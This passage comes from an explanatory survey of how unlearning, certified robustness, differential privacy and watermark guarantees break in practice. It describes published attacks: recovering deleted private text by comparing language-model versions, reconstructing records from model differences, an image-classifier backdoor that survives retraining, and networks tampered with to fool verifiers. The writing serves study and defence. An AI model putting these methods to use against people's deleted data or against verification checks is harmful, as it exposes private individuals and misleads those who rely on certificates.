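*Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) tested an early approach that combined SISA with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can be trained while the main model stays unchanged. With five shards and 16 slices, the approach did much worse than an ordinary fine-tuned BERT model when training data were scarce, probably because each model trained repeatedly on the same few examples. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) also builds exact unlearning on training only a small part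 of the model.

Kuo and colleagues avoid the ensemble by merging models. The company fine-tunes a separate copy of the pretrained model for each user and records how the weights changed. It adds up these changes, applies the total to the pretrained model and discards the copies. To delete a user, it repeats that user's fine-tuning and subtracts the resulting change from the total, which leaves the sum of the other users' changes.

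The subtraction is exact only if the second training run reproduces the first, so the company must use the same random seed, software and hardware. It must also still have the user's data, because it has to train on that data again to remove its effect.

Merging many models lowers accuracy because their changes interfere. With 200 authors from TOFU, a question-and-answer dataset, the merged model did no better than the pretrained model. SIFT-Masks addresses this by choosing a random sign, plus or minus, for every weight before training. Each user's fine-tuning can change a weight only in the chosen direction. A mask then records which weights changed for that user, and the system applies only those changes when answering that user's queries. On TOFU, this raised the probability of the correct answers to 99%. Because each mask depends only on one user's data and the random signs, deleting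 another user's data doesn't affect it.

For 500 users, with SISA set to 20 shards, the formulas of Kuo and colleagues give these costs:

| Method | Users to retrain on after one deletion | Storage, in full models |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everyone's data | 499 | 1 |
| SISA | about 25 | 20 |
| Plain merging | 1 | 1 |
| SIFT-Masks | 1 | about 17 |

SIFT-Masks also needs much more initial training. It took 20 steps per user, or 10,000 for 500 users, while a single model needed at most 800. If all steps use the same compute, SIFT-Masks uses less overall after 12 deletions, provided the company handles them one at a time. If it collects 40 or more deletion requests and retrains once, the single model needs no more compute than SIFT-Masks. The headline 250-fold saving assumes 500 deletions in a row, with a retraining after each.

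The accuracy of SIFT-Masks depends on how much users' data differ. It did well where each user's data were distinctive, but it couldn't match a single model on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, where users' data are similar. New and deleted users get the merged model without a mask, which performs much worse. The experiments used models of 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

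*A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) also merges adapters, but it trains them to make a model forget what it has already learned. The adapters are added to the original model, which was trained on the data to be forgotten, so the method does not guarantee a result equal to a model retrained without that data. The evidence for it comes from experiments, in which it reduced both the return of forgotten material and the loss of other knowledge over a long series of unlearning requests.

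None of the exact methods for unlearning fine-tuning data can unlearn pretraining data. Kuo and colleagues state that their method doesn't apply to models trained another way, such as an existing pretrained model. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) calls unlearning pretraining data efficiently an open problem, and assumes that sensitive fine-tuning data do not also appear in the pretraining data. It suggests that developers keep data they may later have to delete out of pretraining and use it only for fine-tuning.

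That assumption often matters in practice. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its customers' public posts, and one customer asks for deletion. Subtracting her contribution removes everything the model learned from her posts during fine-tuning. But if the developer had already collected the same posts from the web for pretraining, the model may still be able to repeat them, even though the proof of exact unlearning is correct.

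## Ask who can compare the models before and after deletion

The definition of exact unlearning leaves out the old model, which other people may still have. Suppose a company publishes its total wage bill, and Alice asks it to delete her record. Subtracting her salary gives exactly the total the company would have published without her, so the deletion is exact. But anyone who kept the old total can subtract the new one from it and learn her salary. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) call this a differencing attack in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* and note that it works under every definition of unlearning that plain retraining satisfies.

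### Rebuilding a record from two simple models

The same subtraction works on trained models. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, studied an attacker who has a model's weights from before and after a single deletion. Their simplest target is linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each of a person's features by a weight and adding up the results. One feature always equals 1, and its weight is the constant term.

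Let X be the table of everyone's features, y the list of numbers to predict, and C the matrix XᵀX. The old weights satisfy C·w_old = Xᵀy. Deleting a person with features x and outcome y₀ takes xxᵀ out of C and xy₀ out of Xᵀy. Subtracting the equation for the new weights from the one for the old weights gives

C(w_old − w_new) = (y₀ − xᵀw_new) x

The bracket on the right is a single number, so the right-hand side is the deleted person's features multiplied by that number. Because the first feature is 1, dividing the right-hand side by its first entry recovers the other features.

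For example, four employees have worked for 0, 1, 2 and 3 years and received bonuses of 0, 1, 2 and 7 thousand dollars. The best-fitting line has a constant of −0.8 and a slope of 2.2. Without the fourth employee's record, the constant is 0 and the slope is 1. Subtracting the new values from the old ones gives (−0.8, 1.2). C has the rows (4, 6) and (6, 14), and multiplying it by this difference gives (4, 12). Dividing by 4 gives (1, 3), so the missing employee had worked for 3 years. The 4 is the gap between her bonus and the new line's prediction of 3, so her bonus was 7 thousand dollars.

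An attacker rarely knows C, but can estimate it from public records of similar people. With this estimate, Bertran and colleagues reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly from models that predicted income from US census survey data. They also recovered recognisable images from simple image classifiers. They had retrained the model in full in every case, so the attack didn't depend on a flaw in the unlearning. Before any deletion, an attacker could hardly tell whether a given person was in the income data, so the deletion request created most of the risk.

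When several people's records are deleted at once, the right-hand side becomes a weighted sum of their features, which is harder to separate into each person's features. An attacker who has some candidate records can still check which of them are in the sum. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, measured this on linear models that they deliberately overfitted so that there would be something to leak. With only the new model, the attack did no better than guessing, as it did against a retrained model. With the models from before and after deletion, it ranked a deleted record above a comparison record 95.3% of the time for batches of 250 deletions and 99.98% of the time for single deletions, where guessing would score 50%.

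### Recovering deleted text from two language models

Language models don't have a formula like this one, but the difference between two versions still contains information. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, considered a provider that releases a model, receives deletion requests and then releases an exactly unlearned version. An attacker can use both versions, either by downloading the weights or through a service that returns the score of every possible next token. The attacker also knows the first half of each deleted text and wants the second half. With patient records, for example, the attacker might already know a patient's name and date of birth.

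The attack treats the old model as a version of the new one that has moved part of the way towards the deleted text, and extrapolates further in the same direction. For each possible next token, it calculates

log q = log p_new + w(log p_old − log p_new)

and selects the token with the highest q. The strength w was 2 for one of the models they tested, Phi-1.5, and 1.4 for the other, Llama2-7B. A filter removes tokens that the old model considers extremely unlikely.

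Suppose the old model gives "aspirin" a probability of 0.40 and "insulin" 0.35, while the new one gives them 0.50 and 0.20. The old model alone would output "aspirin". With w = 2, q is proportional to p_old²/p_new, which is 0.32 for "aspirin" and 0.61 for "insulin". The attack therefore outputs "insulin", whose probability fell when the record was deleted.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned both models on three datasets: news articles from MUSE, questions about invented authors from TOFU, and biology papers from WMDP. They then repeated the fine-tuning without 10% of the data. For TOFU, the attacker knew the question and wanted the answer. The table shows the share of deleted texts that the attacker completed exactly.

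| Dataset and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

They also deleted 100 of 1,000 simulated patient records. The attacker recovered none of them from the new model, 14 from the old one and 21 from the two together.

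The proof of exact unlearning covers only the first column, where the deletion worked very well. The harm from deletion is the difference between the last two columns, because someone who has the old model can attack it whatever the provider does next. On MUSE, that difference is 12.3 percentage points for Phi-1.5 and 5.4 for Llama2-7B, which had already memorised much of the text.

Whether deletion helps on balance depends on the share s of attackers who kept the old model. The rest have only the new one. For Phi-1.5 on MUSE, the average recovery rate after deletion is 0.4% + 22.0% × s. Without deletion, every attacker would have the old model and recover 10.1%. Deletion lowers the average as long as s is below 44%. The limit for Llama2-7B is 87%.

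Even without any deletion, the attacker may be able to get part of the gain from having both models by comparing the old model with the public pretrained model that the provider started from. That model hasn't seen the private text either. The baseline in the table doesn't use this comparison.

Exact unlearning leaked more than approximate unlearning in another test, with Phi-1.5 on TOFU. The attacker recovered 12.0% of the texts after exact unlearning and between 7.3% and 9.0% after each of six approximate methods. The approximate methods had damaged the model, so comparing the versions before and after deletion revealed less about the deleted text.

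Wu and colleagues tried two defenses. Adding unrelated data, up to ten times as much as they had deleted, lowered the recovery rate only slightly. Adding random noise to the training updates lowered it to about the level of the old model alone, but also removed almost everything the model had learned from fine-tuning.

### How far this carries over to closed services

A provider that publishes weights can't recall them, so the attack applies directly to open-weight models. If a closed service switches off the old version, an attacker would need to have saved that version's scores before the deletion. Wu and colleagues consider this a practical risk, but acknowledge that the old scores may sometimes be unavailable.

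Saved scores are also less useful to an attacker than continued access. Having both models helps when the attack chooses a token that the old model alone would not have chosen, but from then on the attack needs the old model's scores for text the attacker probably never submitted. The rates in the table are for an attacker with unlimited access to both versions, so they likely overstate the risk from saved scores. A service that returns text without scores gives an attacker even less, but limiting the output isn't a reliable defense. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues let the attacker see only the predicted labels, the attack fell to nearly chance level on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

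*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a realistic attacker sees only the final, unlearned model, because the provider releases nothing else. This is reasonable if the provider handles all deletions before launch. It is less convincing when someone asks for deletion because a model already in use has repeated their data, since other users could query that model too. For a closed service, the practical question is how long the old version stays available after the new one appears.

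### Deletion without secrecy

A provider can reply that it promised only to delete the data, not to hide what it had deleted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues read exactness this way, as a guarantee that the model is as if the data had never been used. Cohen and colleagues consider a similar reply, that the exposure is acceptable if Alice knows the risk and still wants her data out of the model. A stricter promise would also rule out useful services. If nobody could ever learn anything from Alice's participation, there could be no public bulletin board with removable messages, because others may read a message before its author removes it.

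The reply is partly fair, but Alice can't accept a risk that nobody has told her about. The reply also doesn't cover risks to other people. Cohen and colleagues show that one person's deletion can expose someone who made no request. Suppose a service publishes the median of five salaries, which are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand dollars, so the published figure is 50. Alice, who earns 70, asks for deletion. The service now has four salaries and publishes the lower of the two middle ones, which is 40. Alice now knows a colleague's salary that she could not have learned if her own had stayed in the data.

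Cohen and colleagues also give an example in which a single publication can be made private, because a median always reveals somebody's value and the leak could be blamed on that instead of on the deletion. A service counts how many times each value occurs and publishes the number of values whose count leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. An attacker has contributed 300 copies of the value 17 and wants to know whether another user also has a 17. The attacker deletes two copies. If nobody else has a 17, 298 copies remain, which leaves remainder 1, and the published number stays the same. If somebody does, 299 remain, which leaves remainder 2, and the published number goes up by one. Deleting a third copy resets the test, and the attacker can move on to the next value.

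In the full version, the attacker asks about many values at once, so the attack works even if the service adds some noise to its answers. For a modified task, the paper proves that an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting them one by one. These tasks are artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary models leak this much, but it does show that such a leak is possible even when the model after deletion matches a retrained one. The paper's proposed definition requires that deletions reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first model and the deleted values already reveal. The published wage bill meets this definition even though it exposes Alice's salary.

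### People who delete because of what a model revealed

A person who holds both models can also use what she learns from them to decide what to delete next, which causes a different problem for the proof. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of a user who sees no reason to request deletion when a model comes out. A few weeks and several updates later, the model starts to repeat her personal information, and she asks the provider to remove it. Her request is adaptive because it depends on what the provider has already published.

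After a deletion, SISA keeps its original random assignment of records to shards, whereas full retraining would make a new one. If the deletion requests don't depend on the assignment, this makes no difference, because the remaining records are still randomly assigned. But the ensemble's answers depend on the assignment, so when people use those answers to choose what to delete, the remaining records are no longer randomly assigned.

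Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) prove this with a simple counterexample in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*. Suppose a dataset contains two copies each of 300 different records, and SISA splits it into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for a record in its shard and "unknown" for any other. SISA then outputs the majority answer.

If the two copies of a record are in different shards, two of the three tables contain its label and the ensemble returns the correct answer. If both copies are in the same shard, two tables return "unknown" and the ensemble fails. The copies are in different shards with probability 2/3, so the ensemble is correct on an average of 200 of the 300 records.

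Suppose everyone whose record the ensemble labels correctly asks for deletion. About 100 pairs remain, each with both copies in one shard, and the ensemble gets all of them wrong. Full retraining would reshuffle the records and get about 67 right. The chance that it would put both copies in the same shard for all 100 pairs is (1/3)^100, or about 2 × 10^(−48). Retraining would therefore practically never produce the model that remains after SISA's deletions.

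The users in this example saw only the ensemble's final answers, so hiding the individual models doesn't restore the guarantee. The deleted records are gone from every lookup table, but the arrangement of the other records still depends on what was deleted.

In a more realistic test, Gupta and colleagues trained ensembles of neural networks on three image datasets and published all the models. Networks tend to be overconfident about images they trained on, so the researchers guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident in the correct label. They then deleted the images they had assigned to half the shards and checked whether the models from those shards became less accurate on average than the others. With full retraining, this would happen in 50% of trials. They ran 300 trials for each setting.

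| Dataset and number of shards | Targeted models less accurate (95% interval) | Ensemble accuracy, no noise | Ensemble accuracy, highest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 95–99% | 44.8% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 | 89–95% | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 | 98–100% | 82.6% | 76.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 | 82–90% | 84.9% | 81.0% |
| MNIST, 2 | 93–98% | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| MNIST, 6 | 85–92% | 97.3% | 91.3% |

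The attack worked with guesses only slightly better than chance. With six shards, the researchers identified the right shard for 20% of MNIST images, compared with 17% for random guessing.

A provider could make the assumption true by collecting all requests before it publishes a final model. But in an example from Cianfarani and Cohen, a man checks the first version, finds that it doesn't repeat his data and does nothing. After the provider processes other people's requests, the final model does repeat his data, and he can no longer object.

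Definitions that exclude adaptive requests remain popular, according to Cianfarani and Cohen, but "non-adaptive" has more than one meaning. They count a request as non-adaptive if it depends only on the first model, while Gupta and colleagues require independence from every published model. The counterexample uses only the first model, so the weaker condition isn't enough for SISA. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) is clearer than most work on this point. It lists as assumptions that requests are independent of the released models and that the provider withdraws each old model when it publishes the next.

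### Repairing the proof with noise

Gupta and colleagues repair the guarantee by using differential privacy to protect the random choices made in training, rather than the training data. The provider adds noise to the ensemble's vote so that the published answers depend very little on the random choices behind any one shard. Deletion requests based on those answers then also depend very little on those choices, so the proof for non-adaptive requests still holds approximately.

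The result is no longer exact. With probability at least 1 − γ over the requests, the probability that unlearning produces a model in any given set is at most e^α times the probability that retraining does, plus β. Unlearning is exact when α, β and γ are all zero.

The repair also changes how SISA assigns data. Each record enters each of the k shards independently, with probability 1/k in the version that has a running-time bound. With 20 shards, a record has a 0.95²⁰ chance of entering none, so about 36% of the data goes unused.

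Every answer also uses up part of a privacy budget. If ε is the total budget, ε′ the amount each answer uses and δ the allowed probability of failure, the provider can give ε²/(8ε′² ln(1/δ)) answers before it must retrain everything. With ε at 0.5, ε′ at 0.01 and δ at one in a million, that is 22 answers. If noise at this level is added to a two-class vote in one standard way, the leading class must be about 900 votes ahead to win 99% of the time, so the ensemble would need more than 900 models.

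The theorem's α grows in proportion to ε²k. For 1,000 shards and the same ε, ε²k is 250, and a bound of e^250 is too large to rule anything out. Gupta and colleagues say that the constants in their theorem won't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. Any such guarantee also needs an implementation in which rounding errors don't undermine the noise.

Adding smaller amounts of noise to the training updates helped in the experiments. At the highest noise level in the table, the attack no longer had a statistically significant effect in any of the six settings. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 6.3 percentage points, and on MNIST with six shards the error rate rose from 2.7% to 8.7%. The test doesn't prove that the guarantee holds at that noise level. For CIFAR-10 with six shards, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 60%, so a moderate effect is still possible.

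Another way to stay safe against adaptive requests is to keep no earlier random choices that could be revealed. Full retraining with a fresh shuffle does this, and so does any method that makes no random choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a method without random choices from fixed image features and a linear model whose weights depend on the data only through sums. To delete a record, the software subtracts its contribution from the sums, solves for the weights again and rechecks any later choices that could have changed. The results matched full retraining in all 2,400 test requests, up to rounding error. The model reached only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with hand-designed features and 98% with features from a large pretrained network, but in the second case the guarantee didn't cover that network's training data.

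None of these repairs protects the model's accuracy, which also depends on who asks for deletion. In Cianfarani and Cohen's image classification experiments, deleting the records that contributed most to accuracy lowered it much more than deleting records at random.

### Which retrained model?

So far the retrained model has been a clear standard, even where it was hard to match. It is no longer clear when a company trains a language model in stages, for example first to follow instructions, then to do mathematics, and then to refuse dangerous requests. Two models that go through the same stages in a different order are trained on the same data but behave differently, so "the model retrained without the deleted data" could refer to several models.

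*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) studies what this means for local unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model using only the data to be deleted. The best-known example is gradient ascent, which changes the weights step by step to make the model worse at predicting that data.

The main proof is for linear regression with more weights than data. Two models learn the same datasets in opposite orders, then undergo the same gradient ascent. Each step moves the weights away from a good fit by an amount proportional to their distance from it, so the gap between the two models grows like compound interest. If it grows by 10% a step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. A single retrained model can't stay close to both, so gradient ascent must fail for at least one of them.

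One objection is that each model should be compared with its own standard, a model retrained through the same stages in the same order. This makes the standard well defined, but in the long run gradient ascent still fails for at least one of the models. The two standards stay a fixed distance apart while the two unlearned models keep moving away from each other, so they can't both stay close to their own standards. The theorem doesn't settle whether both could succeed over a small number of steps.

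Yu and colleagues therefore also tested short runs on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets, placing a set of safety refusals first, second, third or last, and then made the model unlearn the refusals. For some models, the effect on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. The models almost always forgot the refusals most slowly when trained on them last. In a separate test of six training orders, four produced a model that forgot one wording of an answer but kept another with the same meaning, and the other two produced a model that forgot both.

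These experiments show that the outcome depends on the order of training. They don't show which order came closest to retraining, because they weren't designed to measure that. The finding also doesn't apply to SISA and similar methods, which change the training process in advance and repeat their own steps in a fixed order. But it is a serious problem for a provider that edits a finished model and calls it equivalent to a retrained one without stating the order of the training stages.

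Retraining can also be the wrong standard when the goal is to remove a backdoor. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted one in an image classifier by adding a hidden trigger to 1% of its training images, and assumed that the owner had found only a tenth of the altered images. Retraining without those images left the backdoor working 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of trigger, because the model still trained on the other altered images. An exact unlearning method would have reproduced the retrained model, so it would have kept the backdoor too. Editing one layer of the network instead of retraining reduced the rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, although the trigger was still present in earlier layers and the backdoor returned after a few more training steps on altered images.

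## Compare the running code with the proof

The proofs behind certificates, watermarks and private statistics assume exact real numbers and ideal random draws. A program rounds every number to a fixed number of digits and usually calculates its "random" numbers with a formula. So the program can break the guarantee even when the theorem is correct.

### A false certificate from one rounding

Suppose a classifier accepts an input x when 3x − 4 is positive. It accepts x = 2, and the boundary is at 4/3, so the exact certified radius around 2 is 2/3. A computer that keeps three decimal places rounds this up to 0.667. The input 1.333 is exactly 0.667 away from 2, so the certificate covers it. But its score is 3 × 1.333 − 4 = −0.001, so the classifier rejects it.

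Real computers mostly use floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), neighbouring numbers are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ and rounding gives 2²⁴ again. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1. The order of operations can therefore change the result, which never happens when adding real numbers.

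### Attacks inside the certified radius

In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) turn such errors into an attack. They find the direction in which the decision boundary is closest and move the input that way by the full certified radius. They then try thousands of variants that differ only in the last digits, looking for one that changes the decision.

Some verifiers only confirm or reject a radius that the user proposes. For these, Jin and colleagues first found an altered image that changed the decision, then ran the verifier on the original image with the size of that change as the radius. Whenever the verifier confirmed the radius, its certificate was false.

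Rounding also affects the measured size of a change, so the table gives success rates using both ordinary floating-point arithmetic and a guaranteed upper bound on the size, which is the stricter test. The theorems imply that every rate should be zero.

| Classifier | Certification method | Success, ordinary measurement | Success, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
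| 45 linear classifiers for pairs of handwritten digits | exact formula | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron | β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons | mixed-integer programming | 15.83% | not tested |
| The same, trained to have positive hidden-layer weights | mixed-integer programming | 60.76% | not tested |

The rate for random classifiers levels off near 50% because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time and too small otherwise.

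These rates measure how often a certificate was false, but not by how much. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful change had size 333.6087764918924. An attacker who can make that change can probably make a slightly larger one, so the error barely reduces the owner's security.

Rounding errors grow with the numbers involved, so subtracting a small safety margin from every radius won't always work. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier with an error of about 1,000, though its radius by their formula was above 10¹⁶.

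They repair this with interval arithmetic. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, and reports the lower end of the final interval. In the example above, the interval for 2/3 runs from 0.666 to 0.667, so the program certifies 0.666, which is correct. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded. Jin and colleagues did not test the repair on neural networks.

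### Noise that reveals where it started

Jin and colleagues also reported success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. They object that the attack tried many candidates and counted a narrow majority among noisy copies as a changed decision, so some successes could be luck. The results fit this objection, since at the noise level with the highest rate, success fell to 4.79% when the number of noisy copies rose from 100 to 10,000. More copies reduce sampling error but would not obviously reduce rounding error.

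Voráček and Hein found a more basic problem. The smoothing theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, and rounding can almost eliminate that overlap. They illustrate this with an 8-bit format in which the numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.25 apart. Subtracting 4.5 from 6.5 gives 2, and subtracting 4.25 gives 2.25. The format has no number between 4.25 and 4.5, so noise can't turn 6.5 into 2.125, even though the format can represent 2.125.

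A classifier can use these gaps to work out which input a noisy copy came from. In their simplest example, the input is a single number x, and the classifier returns 1 if (x − a) + a still equals x after rounding, where a is 210/255. With a noise level of 0.5, almost all noisy copies of a pass this test, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. The standard program certifies that the decision stays the same within 1.26 of a, but 0 is only 0.82 away and gets the other decision.

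They then built a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two groups. It had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3, yet a change of size 1 or less could flip each of its decisions. A dishonest company that knew a regulator's test images could use such a classifier for those images and an ordinary network for everything else.

Their sound version draws each pixel's noisy brightness level directly as a whole number, rather than adding noise to the pixel. It does this using random integers and a table of probabilities calculated to high precision. For the rigged example, it certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct. On ordinary networks, certified accuracy hardly changed, so the standard method had probably produced few seriously wrong certificates there.

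Voráček and Hein call the extra cost negligible, which is true if the program uses the same noise for every image:

| Time per image | Standard | Sound, same noise for all images | Sound, fresh noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing noise means the certificates' errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise could make many certificates wrong at once. It doesn't lower the confidence in any single certificate, but that confidence level assumes that nobody chose the images after seeing the noise.

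### What later verifiers do

Interval arithmetic bounds the exact result of a calculation, but a deployed network produces a rounded one, and its hardware may add numbers in a different order. For example, when 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ is computed from left to right in the 32-bit format, every step is exact and the interval contains only 2. A processor that starts with 2²⁴ and adds each 1 separately before subtracting 2²⁴ gets 0, outside the interval.

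Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like this in digit classifiers, so that the result of the sum could make the predictions wrong. On the same graphics card and with the same software, one of their networks was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time. In other networks, the number format or a rarer order of addition triggered the wrong predictions.

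Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, and all ten missed both the number-format trigger and the hardest order-of-addition trigger. The number-format trigger worked as designed, but the hardest order-of-addition trigger never activated in any of the eight environments they tried. They conclude that a verifier has to account for the precision, rounding rules and order of operations that the deployed network will use.

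Their networks were sabotaged, so the results don't show how often ordinary networks get false certificates. Murray (2026) looked at both sabotaged and ordinary networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He attacked a certifier that has a machine-checked proof and calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors. But the proof assumes that the network also calculates exactly, which real networks don't.

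On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray's search found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and none at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3. He then tampered with the weights, adding a constant of a million or more inside each network and subtracting its effect at the output. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating point, adding a large number to a small one loses the small number's last digits. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet Murray refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates, and 7.9% of those for the tampered CIFAR-10 network. Rounding therefore seems a minor risk for a company certifying a network it trained itself, but a more serious one for a buyer who gets the weights from someone else.

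Murray's own certifier also allows for rounding in the network. This reduces the share of images it can certify:

| Model, 32-bit | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, after measuring the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

With 16-bit numbers, it could not certify any images. Its theory has a machine-checked proof, but these figures come from a separate Python implementation that the proof doesn't cover.

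Most other verifiers still ignore rounding in the network. Murray lists several that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations, including α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that the competition's file format doesn't specify the order of operations, so the same network can give different results on different platforms. It proposes translating each network into C code and verifying that code instead.

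The competition's organisers have run into the problem themselves. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and not on another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe the current compromise in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). A counterexample refutes a rival's proof only if it breaks the property with no numerical tolerance when the organisers run it with fixed software versions. One that misses by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't count against the rival, so two tools can get full points for opposite answers. The organisers acknowledge that the answer in such borderline cases depends on the implementation.

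### Differential privacy

Rounding did more damage in differential privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. A common method adds random noise from the Laplace distribution to the true answer. In theory the noise can take any value, so any dataset could produce any published number.

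Suppose instead that a program can only produce noise of 0, ±0.3, ±0.7 or ±1.2. If the true count is 10, the program may publish 9.7. If one more person is in the data, the count is 11 and the program can never publish 9.7. Anyone who sees 9.7 and knows that the count is either 10 or 11 can therefore tell that the person is not in the data. The probability of publishing 9.7 is positive when the count is 10 and zero when it is 11, so no finite ε can bound the ratio between them.

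*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that the standard way of generating Laplace noise leaves gaps like these, on a much finer scale. All four publicly available general-purpose systems were vulnerable, and an attacker needed only a few queries. The last digits are more dangerous here than in robustness certificates because the system publishes them, so an attacker can read them without having to find an input near a boundary.

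Mironov's remedy, the snapping mechanism, limits the answer to a fixed range and rounds it to a coarse grid. In an example from *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* (2021), ε is 1/32 and every published number is a multiple of 32. *PSI (Ψ)* (2016) describes a data-sharing system whose developers implemented the mechanism but did not make it the default, because they found its answers much less useful than those with ordinary Laplace noise.

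*The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) avoids floating point by drawing the noise from whole numbers, much as Voráček and Hein later did for images. Its method loses no privacy or accuracy, but it requires more complex sampling programs.

Even a repaired proof depends on the number format. Mironov's theorem for 64-bit numbers guarantees a privacy loss of at most ε + 2⁻⁴⁹Bε, where B is the limit on the size of the answer. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) proves a bound of ε + 2⁻⁶Bε for a 16-bit version. With ε = 1 and B = 8, the extra loss is about 10⁻¹⁴ for the 64-bit version and 0.125 for the 16-bit one.

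### The hash function in a watermark

Watermark proofs assume that the numbers from the keyed function are independent and random. In practice, the code generates them with the help of a hash function chosen partly for speed. Ceppi and Sanchez (2026), in *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, found that the choice of hash function can affect the text. Their watermark, like KGW, raises the scores of green tokens by an amount δ, so it isn't distribution-preserving.

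They compared KGW with their own version, which differed both in how it selected green tokens and in its hash function. A third version combined the new selection method with the old hash. At the strongest setting (δ = 10, with a quarter of tokens green), the watermark raised perplexity by these amounts:

| Selection of green tokens | Hash function | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | 10.60 |
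| new | old | 10.67 |
| new | new | 14.89 |

The hash function therefore explains the whole difference at this setting. Lower perplexity usually suggests better text, but here it came with repetition. Unwatermarked text scored about 0.70 for diversity, compared with 0.40 for text generated with the old hash and 0.62 with the new one. Ceppi and Sanchez explain that the old hash gave similar contexts similar green sets, which steered the model towards the same tokens repeatedly. They found no significant difference in perplexity or diversity with δ at 2 or below, which they consider the practical range.

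The hash also affected the rate of false alarms. In theory, the detector's scores for unwatermarked text have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With half of the tokens green, the measured standard deviation was 1.26 with the old hash and 1.14 with the new one. If the scores follow a bell curve with the measured means and standard deviations, a threshold of 4 would flag about 1 in 2,300 unwatermarked texts with the old hash and 1 in 6,100 with the new one, instead of the theoretical 1 in 32,000.

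Nobody has shown the same effect in a distribution-preserving watermark. But the proofs for those watermarks depend on the same assumption about the keyed function, so a provider should test the hash it actually uses.

### How verified software fares in practice

Software engineers have more experience with machine-checked proofs, and their results are encouraging for the parts of a program that a proof covers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs and checked whether different compilers translated them correctly. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning, including CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof. But CompCert's errors were outside the verified part, and after the developers fixed them, about six processor-years of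 testing found no more wrong code.

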